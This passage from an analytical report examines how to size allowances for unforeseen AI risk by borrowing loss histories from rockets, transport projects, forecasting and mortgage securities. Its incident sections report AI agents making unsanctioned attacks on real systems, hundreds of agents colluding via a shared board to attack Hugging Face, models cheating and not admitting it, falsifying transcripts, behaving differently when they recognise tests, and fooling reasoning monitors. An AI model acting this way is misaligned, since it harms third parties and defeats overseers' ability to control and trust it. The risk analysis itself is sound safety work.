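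This was partly because the project's managers assumed they could remove or control many of the risks. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* concluded that the strategy behind those assumptions had no effect because nobody implemented it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by reducing its allowance because of safeguards it has designed but not yet put into use.

For the later extension to Newhaven, the council commissioned Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project*. The council approved a budget of about £207 million, including money for risk and optimism, and the extension opened in 2023 within that budget. This is encouraging, but any project will stay within a large enough budget. To check an uplift meant to give an 80% chance of staying within budget, an analyst needs many projects and should find that about one in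 five went over; if none did, the uplift was too high.

People also disagree about why projects overrun. In *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* (Forster, 2018), the engineering researcher Peter Love argues that Flyvbjerg has "fooled many people" into blaming delusion or deception. Flyvbjerg replied that research shows the method works. An uplift can be the right size whatever the cause of overruns, provided the cause stays the same. But if promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval, they can respond to a 57% uplift by lowering their original estimate further. Flyvbjerg expects less from the method where political or commercial pressure is the main problem. A company that wants to release an AI model is under similar pressure, which is a reason for someone else to choose the reference class and the confidence level.

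The reference class also needs updating. The Department for Transport's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* explains that the British government later paid to add more cases of each project type. It could do so because Britain finishes new roads and railways every year.

### Forecasts of AI progress

In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in relevant fields, and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the scores. The table shows the probabilities that each group assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

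| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated how fast progress would be, the superforecasters by more. Faster progress in language models affected all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four independent ones.

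The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Correcting these forecasts for the technological pessimism seen in the AI questions would have made them even worse.

Superforecasters often start from base rates, but these scores compare groups of people, not their methods. The closest thing to a test of base rates is a comparison of forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Across the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about quantities that change slowly and about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that always predicts "no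 disaster" scores extremely well until the first disaster, so its success does not justify a small allowance for unforeseen risk.

For AI, the base rate has to be a rate of change, because past performance goes out of date within months. Even forecasts that extend a trend can be too low. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated trends to the end of 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that his numbers were too low. In his comparison of forecasts over 18 months, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

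More recent surveys show the same error over shorter periods. In late 2025, the median expert on a standing panel expected the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The score is a rough measure of ability, though, because it is based on only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved 5.

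In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The record at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. So more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by December had happened by 8 May.

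An allowance that depends on a forecast of what next year's models can do should reflect these errors. But the errors can't be used to calculate how large the allowance should be, because nobody has a reliable way to convert a model's ability to complete longer tasks or score higher on tests into a probability of harm.

### Forecasts of catastrophe

No one can yet score forecasts of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and those forecasts differ widely. In an exercise with 22 participants chosen because they disagreed, the more worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

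In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks were all close to zero, so forecasters' records so far give little guidance on whose view of those risks to trust. Only some of the scored questions concerned AI, so the result does not settle whether people who foresaw AI progress were also more worried. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had expected this kind of difficulty, because feedback on long-term risks is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

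### What carries over to rare AI harm

Forecasting tournaments and transport budgets have many past cases and outcomes common enough to check, but an allowance for rare AI harm has neither. The rail uplifts come from 46 projects, so about nine of them lie beyond the 80% level. NASA's margin ratios for new rockets come mainly from four programmes. Three have ratios of 4 or less, which covers only 75%, so an assessor who wanted 80% confidence would have to rely entirely on the fourth, Soyuz and its sister rocket, with a ratio of up to 9. A 99% level would be meaningless with so few programmes.

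A developer can still follow some of the procedure. It can write down its risk estimate before release, list several analogues before looking at their loss rates, and decide in advance how to turn those rates into an allowance. It can also test rates from analogues on frequent failures, much as banks test their daily loss forecasts. For example, it could forecast how often its agents will delete the wrong file next month, once with the rate from earlier models and once without, and compare both forecasts with the actual count. If using the rate made the forecast more accurate, the developer would have grounds for using it, but only for that kind of failure.

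## AI's own incidents, and where the analogies fail

During 2026, AI developers and government testers published several counts of AI misbehaviour and the number of runs they had checked, so outsiders can calculate some AI failure rates, though none for ordinary use. The incidents also show where loss histories from rockets, reactors and insurance do not apply to *goal-directed systems*, which select actions by their expected effect on an objective and change those actions when blocked.

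### Failure rates from government tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models partly by giving AI agents a simulated computer network to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which AISI ran such a challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but a human maintainer refused it. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

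| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to about 7% (by the rule of three), so they don't show that the other five models were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% for Mythos 5 is also less certain than it would be if its 43 runs were independent, because most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and that agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. If the correlation between each pair of runs were just 0.1, the 43 runs would provide about as much information as 8 independent ones.

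AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination that ordinary users don't get. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within its intended scope. OpenAI adds that the agents had no explicit rules for using the internet. The 8% figure is therefore the share of runs with unsanctioned actions on hard hacking tasks under permissive conditions, and it doesn't measure losses.

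In September, AISI published results from a simulation in which no attack could reach a real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had again switched off the filters. AISI said the main limitation was that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

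To turn the 29.2% into a rate for ordinary use, a developer would need two more numbers: the share $w$ of real runs that resemble the test, and the share $b$ of attempts that its safeguards would block. If $p$ is the rate in the test, such situations contribute

$$w\,p\,(1-b)$$

to the overall rate. If 1 real run in 10,000 resembles the test and safeguards block 95% of attempts, this is about 1.5 in a million. If 1 run in 100 resembles it and safeguards block half, it is about 1.5 in 1,000. The test result is the same in both cases, and nobody has published a good estimate of $w$ or $b$.

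A developer can't avoid the problem by using the tests only to compare models, because different tests can rank the same models differently. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that, in a test OpenAI reported, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That is the reverse of AISI's ranking. Both results can be correct, because the tests put the models in different situations. But a developer who used Sol's failure rate as an estimate of Astra's would have set it too high for OpenAI's test and too low for AISI's.

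Minor misbehaviour has been more predictable. AISI also counted how often models cheated in its cyber tests, for example by using a prohibited shortcut. According to the news site The Decoder, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, so GPT-5.5's rate would have been a close forecast of Sol's. For attacks outside the test's scope, the same method would have forecast a rate of zero for Sol, based on GPT-5.5's record, and 6.3% for Astra, based on Sol's. A borrowed rate that works for frequent, minor failures can therefore still miss a large increase in serious ones.

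### Seven runs and two denominators

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All three happened during hacking exercises in which the model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of individual runs) in which it believed a model could have reached the internet.

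That search missed a batch of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It found no other case as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs in all, four in one incident and one in each of the others.

The first search gives 6 runs in 141,000, or about 1 in 23,500. The second gives 7 in 481 million, or about 1 in 69 million. The rates differ by a factor of about 3,000, almost entirely because the second search covered far more runs. Anthropic deliberately made that search broad and included many runs in which the model had no opportunity to attack anyone, so 1 in 69 million is far too low as a rate for exposed agents. But 1 in 23,500 may also be too low, because the runs that matter most are those in which a model had a hacking task, an open connection and conflicting signs of whether its surroundings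 were real, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those there were.

An allowance for unforeseen risk should also reflect what Anthropic expected before the incidents. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe, and none had included an exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its scope. But Anthropic had already seen milder forms of the same behaviour, such as models interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing a task. In this respect the incidents resemble the Space Shuttle accidents, which also came from known but underestimated dangers.

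### Seven hundred agents and one attack

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest AI example so far of losses that share a cause. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another during an evaluation, had communicated on a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

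The 700 are about 58% of the agents on the board. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and if it launched 20,000, the 700 were only 3.5% of them. Neither percentage helps much in forecasting another such event, because the agents didn't act independently. Those that attacked Hugging Face had found the board and joined a project already under way. If 20,000 agents each had an independent 3.5% chance of joining an attack, a repeat of the evaluation would almost always produce between 650 and 750 attackers. With agents recruiting through a shared board, the number could vary much more. Without the board, there might have been no joint attack, and a few more days could have brought in many more agents.

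CrowdStrike's faulty update also caused millions of losses at once, but each computer crashed separately, and one crash did not make the next worse. METR found that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, partly because some risked their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the group. Losses can therefore grow faster than the number of agents, so an insurer that multiplied the damage one agent can do by 700 could underestimate the total.

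The investigation has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and did not have a record of all the agents' activity. They relied heavily on AI tools to read very long transcripts, and they describe those tools as often unreliable. Their counts are approximate, but errors of a few per cent would not affect the argument about correlation.

### What incident databases leave out

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents, but their entries are hard to turn into rates. The AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* page lists the whole AISI episode as one incident, which someone else could count as 10 runs or 19 actions. The OECD's monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, and its entry *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) concerns a case where the news article described no actual harm. A count that mixes such entries with real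 losses measures concern more than damage.

The number of entries also depends on which companies publish their failures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany new models) and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. A company that looks harder for failures and publishes more of them will have more entries, even if its models are no more dangerous. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not notice or report.

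A rise in reports also need not mean a rise in incidents, because an event may be counted months after it happens. Anthropic's count rose from three to four in August because of an event in January. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute for monitoring them, because AISI found that every model it tested for cheating had attempted it and that the models did not reliably report it when asked.

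Cases from later in 2026 have the same gaps. In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files, according to Help Net Security. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* mentions an "AI-powered" hack that took some of the UK welfare department's online services down for days. This could mean an agent that exceeded its instructions or a criminal who used AI as a tool, and those risks have different exposures. Neither report gives the number of comparable runs that ended without trouble.

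Incident databases can still show which kinds of failure are possible and help an assessor extend a list of scenarios. Investigators would also need records of uneventful runs to calculate rates. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to search a developer's training data for similar incidents, which would supply part of the missing denominator, the total number of runs.

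### A new model can undo the record

When engineers fix a fault in a rocket, later flights of the same rocket normally keep the fix, which is why NASA could fit curves in which the risk halved about every 40 flights. An AI developer can also fix a model, but may soon replace it with one that has different abilities and faults.

AISI's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy, shows how abrupt the change can be. AISI spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the test in every run they completed (12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra). If AISI had run GPT-5.6 Sol a thousand times without a success, the rule of three would have correctly put that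 model's chance of success below 0.3%, but the bound would have been useless for predicting how its successors would perform.

The test measured what the models could do when told to attack, not how often they would attack unprompted. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a setup mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. An insurer that took this advice literally would give little weight to several years of its own claims data.

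AISI had the same difficulty with its own precautions. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Its clean record with the earlier models did not show that open access would be safe with later ones.

NASA's table allows a margin ratio of zero after 125 uses of "the same or an equivalent" system. For AI, an assessor would have to show that a new model is equivalent to the old one before counting any of the old model's uses toward a lower margin.

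A new model can also be safer. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, showed the same kinds of behaviour about 30% of the time. A change of model is therefore a reason to give the old record less weight, whether that record was good or bad.

### Safeguards against a system that searches

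Reactor analysts estimate how often valves, pumps and operators will fail, and how often one cause will disable several of them at once. These failures can combine in unexpected ways, but a reactor does not search for a way past its safeguards, whereas an AI agent may try another route when a safeguard blocks the first. AISI says that the agent behind most of the unsanctioned actions kept searching for a way to complete its task, and that some of the routes it found involved trying to deceive real people.

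Suppose a system has 20 possible routes past its safeguards, and engineers correctly estimate that each has a 5% chance of being open. An accident that hits one route at random gets through 5% of the time. An agent that can try all 20 succeeds if any of them is open, and if the routes are independent, the probability of that is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{20} = 64\%.$$

The engineers' estimate for each route is correct in both cases. But using the 5% as the chance of a breach would be wrong when the agent can choose the route.

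Brown and Cox (2011) made a similar argument about terrorism in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Terrorists can research several attacks before choosing one, so they may act on information that the defenders don't have. The defenders' probabilities can then be a poor guide even if their experts are unbiased and well calibrated. Brown and Cox recommend robust decision analysis, which in practice means looking for defences that work tolerably well under a range of assumptions about the attacker, rather than the best defence for a single estimate.

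Their argument concerns people who intend harm, whereas Anthropic found no evidence that the agents in its incidents had goals beyond the assigned task. But an agent can make the same calculation without malice if it has an objective, several routes to it, and some way of finding out which are open. An agent given a nearly impossible hacking task meets those conditions, while one summarising a document usually doesn't, because no safeguard blocks it from finishing the summary. The size of the correction therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and a single multiplier for all of a developer's agents would be too high for most runs and too low for a few.

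### Software, pathogens and human attackers

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound on software failures assumes that people keep using a program in the same way. A fault that causes a problem once in 5,000 years of normal use is harmless to most customers because nobody is trying to trigger it. An agent searching the program for weaknesses might find the fault in hours. AISI planted no attack path in Zero Energy, yet both Astra models found one.

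This also affects the ordinary software around an AI model, such as a program that checks an agent's permissions. Although the checker is conventional code, its past failure rate comes from users who mostly weren't testing its limits. That rate could rise when a more persistent agent starts using the checker, even if the code stays the same.

Pathogens are a closer analogy for AI agents because they mutate, and the variants that spread best become more common. But a virus can't plan, so it can't behave differently during an inspection or wait for a day when a worker forgets a glove. The infection rate of about 0.2% a year that Lipsitch and Inglesby used therefore mostly reflects what people and equipment do. With an agent, the chance of a breach also depends on the agent's abilities, so containment that holds one model can fail with the next.

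Cyber insurance, terrorism models and the gaming of credit ratings are the closest analogues on this point because they involve human adversaries, who plan. Their records already include people who noticed a weakness and changed tactics. AI attacks differ in their speed and in the number of adversaries. After ransomware spread, the loss ratios of American cyber insurers took about three years to triple, so insurers with annual policies had time to raise their prices. In the Hugging Face attack, the first message on the board used appeared on the evening of 8 July, and less than three days later, on the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents were involved.

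Agents are also cheap to copy. A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so 1,000 runs in parallel would cost about $168,000 and finish within days. Attack rates for human criminals depend on how many skilled criminals there are and how long they take, so an analyst who applies those rates to agents assumes the same limits. Jackson and colleagues note that the standard frameworks for measuring cyber risk assume human attackers with fairly stable characteristics, and cannot represent rapid growth in capability.

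Some of the borrowed data would still be useful after this change. Restoring a hospital's computers probably costs about the same whether a person or an agent disabled them, so the severity of past cyber losses may be a better guide than their frequency. But if agents can attack a thousand hospitals at once, specialists who repair networks will be scarce, and each repair will take longer and cost more.

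### When a model recognises a test

Learning from test failures requires tests that resemble real use. A rocket engine on a test stand burns the same way whether or not engineers are measuring it, but an AI model may act differently if it detects that it is being tested.

Let $r$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $p_T$ its failure rate when it treats a situation as a test, and $p_R$ its failure rate when it treats one as real. The rate that testers observe is

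$$p_{\text{obs}} = r\,p_T + (1-r)\,p_R.$$

Suppose the model fails in 1% of situations it treats as real and recognises 90% of tests. If it never fails when it recognises a test, testers will observe a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate. But if it fails 5% of the tests it recognises, because it treats their consequences as imaginary, testers will observe 4.6%, nearly five times the true rate. Without knowing $p_T$ and $p_R$ separately, testers can't tell whether to adjust the observed rate up or down.

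In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which suggests that the 30% could overstate what they would do in reality. But Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic reran that incident from various points, editing the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's statements about its surroundings are therefore a weak basis for adjusting a test result.

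Repairs could make the error worse. If a developer trains a model on the tests it failed, the model may learn to recognise those tests without changing its behaviour elsewhere. In that case, $p_T$ falls and $p_R$ stays the same, so a developer that reduces its allowance because the observed rate has improved does so even though the real risk has not fallen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes more generally that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

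Agents can also make the record of an incident less reliable. METR found falsified passages, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident. In Anthropic's tests, one type of monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Accident investigators often deal with missing data and unreliable witnesses, but rockets don't alter their own flight data. An assessor who borrows an old loss history should therefore check how the failures were discovered. If they were recorded because they were obvious, as rocket explosions are, a similar count for AI agents will be less complete.

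### What exists in place of a full risk estimate

NASA's table applies only to estimates of known risk that come from a thorough probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) consistent with the records of similar systems. No frontier AI system has a public estimate that meets this condition. Researchers have proposed several partial substitutes.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides risk modeling into two steps. An assessor first builds scenarios that trace each cause of harm to its consequences, then estimates how likely and how severe each scenario is. The paper finds that published attempts at the second step mostly measure what models can do. A model's score on a hacking test is only one input to a risk estimate, because it omits who would attack, which targets they would choose and how much damage would follow. Published scenarios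 also tend to cover one field at a time, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and often only part of the path to harm.

If the list of known risks is incomplete, the missing ones can use up the allowance that a margin ratio is meant to provide for unforeseen risk. Suppose there are five equally large areas of known risk and a developer has estimated only one of them, at 1 in 10,000 a year. The full known risk is 5 in 10,000. With a margin ratio of 4, the developer would add 4 in 10,000 for unforeseen risk and report a total of 5 in 10,000. The added amount would only cover the four known areas that the developer had not estimated.

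Jackson and colleagues describe a broader adaptation of PRA by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and others. Assessors work through a structured list of a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, and trace how each could lead to harm. They also work backward from harms to the features that would make them possible. This should find more scenarios than starting from a few well-known attacks. But the result is a risk band with documented assumptions, not a single probability from historical failure data, so a margin ratio could at most multiply the edges of the band.

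They also compare two more quantitative proposals. One estimates the probability of each step in a scenario. The other uses a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the ones before it. The difference matters when one ability helps with several steps. Suppose an attack has three steps with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30%. Multiplying them as if they were independent gives 6%. But if a model that succeeds at the first step has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the other two, the chance of the whole attack is about 40%. Touzet and colleagues say that published estimates tend to neglect this dependence.

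A Bayesian network can take in new evidence, such as a test result or an incident, without being rebuilt. But experts have to supply most of the probabilities, and large networks need many. Jackson and colleagues drew their agenda from a workshop with 22 experts, and it still lists how to validate a model as an open question. NASA's condition requires an estimate that agrees with the records of similar systems. This is the hardest part to meet for AI, because the estimates would have to be right about harms that have rarely or never happened.

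### Why borrowed figures may also be too high

These failures of analogy don't justify multiplying every borrowed figure, because adaptation is a matter of degree. Criminals, traders and viruses adapt too, and many AI systems do routine work with few choices and little access. In the Anthropic incidents, the models pursued only the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers similar incidents unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but its search of 481 million transcripts, which included many runs that weren't hacking exercises, is some evidence for it.

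Developers can also test AI in ways that rocket engineers could not test rockets. Atlas had ten failures in 19 flights, and each failure destroyed a rocket. A developer can run a model thousands of times, return it to the moment before a failure, and change one detail and see what happens, as Anthropic did. An allowance based on early rockets includes faults that only a flight could expose, but testing should expose some of the equivalent faults in AI.

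Monitoring can make searching riskier for the agent. In the earlier example, an agent with 20 routes to try had a 64% chance of getting through. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt before it takes effect, and the developer stops the agent as soon as it is caught, that chance falls to about 30%. If the monitor catches half of all attempts, the chance is just under 5%, about the same as for an accident that hits a single route at random. Persistence then gives the agent no advantage, because each further attempt is another chance of being caught.

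The calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well on every attempt. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviours in its incidents, and that the classifiers in one of its products would have blocked two of the three main incidents. These results are encouraging, but two out of three is compatible with a true blocking rate anywhere from about 10% to 99%. Anthropic also tested the monitors on incidents it had already found, and the next serious failure may look different. AISI says that how to find failures that have not occurred in earlier models is an urgent and open technical question.

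A developer can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, whereas nobody can recall a rocket after launch. AISI stopped its runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But by then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for three days, and Anthropic found its January incident only in August. An assessor can reduce a borrowed allowance because the developer can withdraw the model, but the reduction should depend on both how long failures usually go unnoticed and how quickly the developer can act after finding one.

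## Choosing among analogies that give different answers

An assessor who bases an AI system's allowance for unforeseen risk on another technology's loss history has many histories to choose from, and some differ by a factor of more than 100. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Every case belongs to many classes with different rates, and no formal rule selects one.

### Why no rule selects the class

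The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). Both figures could be true, yet they support opposite conclusions about whether an Englishman with consumption should live there. The same problem arises with an AI system that runs a chemical plant. The system is a plant controller, a piece of software and a new product from a company rushing to release it, and each class has its own accident rate.

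Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, advised using the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics. This works for a car insurer, which may have thousands of customers of the same age in the same city. But the narrowest class for the AI system is plants run by the same version of the same model, and no such plants exist yet. Wider classes have more cases, but those cases resemble the system less, and the advice doesn't include a minimum number of cases.

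A narrow class with a short record can also mislead. According to MacKenzie, mortgage-based CDOs (securities built from other securities) issued from 2001 to 2003 did not perform catastrophically. IFR reports that 78% of those issued in 2007 had an "event of default". An investor in 2007 who followed Reichenbach's advice would have relied on the record of the older CDOs, because the new ones had no record yet.

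Reichenbach also considered cases like Venn's, with good statistics for two classes and none for their overlap. He thought nobody could draw a conclusion without more data. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* argues that a reasonable and informative conclusion is often possible. One way to reach one is to treat membership of each class as a piece of evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, give a formula for combining two such pieces:

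$$o = \frac{o_1\,o_2}{o_0},$$

where $o_1$ and $o_2$ are the odds of an accident in the two classes and $o_0$ is the odds in the whole population. If 2% of new systems have an accident, 2% of hurried projects do, and the overall figure is 1%, the formula gives about 4% for a system that is both new and hurried. This holds only if novelty and hurry are independent of each other, both among systems that have accidents and among those that don't. If nearly all new systems are hurried and nearly all hurried systems are new, the two figures describe the same systems and the answer is close to 2%. The formula replaces the missing data with an assumption about them.

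Thorn (2017), in *On the preference for more specific reference classes*, shows that precise statistics for a broad class can often supply an estimate for a narrower class within it, even when the narrow class has almost no cases. Actuaries do something similar when they give a short record a low credibility weight. The broad-class estimate is less useful if the assessor has a specific reason to think the narrow class is more dangerous.

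Treating probabilities as personal degrees of belief doesn't remove the problem either. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives people guidance. Someone deciding how confident to be that the plant is safe still has to decide which facts about the plant to rely on.

### Four answers for one plant

Engineers at the chemical plant from the start of this report estimate the known risk at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Suppose the company has four analogues. Each gives a *multiplier*, which is the total risk divided by the known risk. The multiplier equals the margin ratio plus 1.

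| Analogue | Multiplier | Total risk a year |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | 2 | 0.2% |
| Space Shuttle | 5 | 0.5% |
| Soyuz and Molniya rockets | 10 | 1% |
| Mortgage securities rated AA− | about 230 | 23% |

The rocket multipliers come from NASA's table of margin ratios. The last multiplier matches the popular figure for failed credit ratings but has a clearer source. According to MacKenzie's data, Standard & Poor's (S&P) assumed that 0.053% of AA− mortgage securities would default within three years, and 12.03% had defaulted by July 2009, which is 227 times the assumed rate.

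The plant passes with Delta's multiplier, only just passes with the Shuttle's, and fails with the other two. Averaging the four totals doesn't settle the matter:

| | All four analogues | Rockets only |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 6.2% | 0.57% |
| Geometric mean | 1.2% | 0.46% |

The mortgage securities account for 93% of the arithmetic mean of all four. Even if the company gave them a weight of only 2% and divided the rest equally among the rockets, the mean would be about 1%, nearly twice the figure for the rockets alone. If the company leaves the securities out, the plant fails if it uses the arithmetic mean and passes if it uses the geometric mean.

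### Arithmetic or geometric mean

Tammet and colleagues show that the arithmetic mean is correct when one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a regulator licenses 1,000 plants, 250 at each of the four risk levels in the table. About 62 plants will have an accident each year, but a regulator who used the geometric mean would expect only 12. *Average probabilities, not log odds* reaches the same conclusion for a case where one expert puts a probability at 1% and another at 10%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 3.2%, but someone who doesn't know which expert to trust should use the average, 5.5%.

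The argument for the geometric mean is that a very low forecast may reflect real knowledge. If one forecaster says 10%, moving the other's forecast from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million hardly changes the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean a great deal. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) reports that geometric averaging typically does better on real data, but that evidence concerns forecasts of the event itself. Delta's low multiplier doesn't mean that anyone has inspected the AI system and found it safe, so it shouldn't count as much as a confident forecast.

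Methods from forecasting can go badly wrong here. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which tournament forecasts improved when researchers took the geometric mean of the odds and moved the result further from 50%. For the plant, the geometric mean gives a risk of 1.3%. One version of the method doubles the distance from 50% on the log-odds scale, which would lower the estimate to 0.017%, well below the 0.1% risk the engineers have already identified.

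Each kind of mean can also give inconsistent answers. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that geometric pooling can give a different total when the assessor splits an event into parts, and that arithmetic pooling can give a different answer depending on whether the assessor averages before or after updating on new data. It adds that no formula avoids both problems.

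Suppose one analogue implies a 1% chance of a fire and a 0.1% chance of a leak, another implies the reverse, and the two accidents can't happen together. The total is 1.1% under either analogue. But if the assessor takes the geometric mean for each accident and adds the results, the total is about 0.6%. A developer could nearly halve its estimate just by dividing accidents into more categories.

The arithmetic mean becomes inaccurate as the plant builds up its own record. If the mortgage multiplier's 23% annual risk were correct, the plant would have only a 7% chance of going ten years without an accident. After ten accident-free years, Bayes' theorem therefore reduces the weight on that multiplier from 25% to 2.5%, and the mean falls from 6.2% to 1.1%. An assessor who averaged the four totals again would still get 6.2%. This problem is easier to fix, because the assessor can set the weights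 at the start and update them as the record grows.

The arithmetic mean is therefore the better choice for an allowance, although it treats the four analogues as the only possibilities and the AI system may not match any of them. The assessor also has to choose the weights. Three of the four multipliers come from one NASA study, so an assessor might reasonably give the rockets half the total weight and the mortgage securities the other half, which raises the mean to about 12%. Entering all ten credit grades from MacKenzie's table as separate analogues would instead leave the rockets with very little influence.

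### Matching on the causes of surprise

An allowance covers what engineers miss, so the company should choose an analogue whose assessors might be wrong for the same reasons as the AI system's assessors. Older plant controllers handle the same chemicals as the AI system, but that doesn't show they are similar in this way. The four analogues compare as follows.

| Analogue | New technology or tight coupling | Time pressure | People adapted to the risk estimate | Losses arrived together |
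|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | Little | Mild | No | No |
| Shuttle | Yes | Significant | No | No |
| Soyuz and Molniya | Yes | Extreme | No | No |
| Mortgage securities | Yes | Strong | Yes | Yes |

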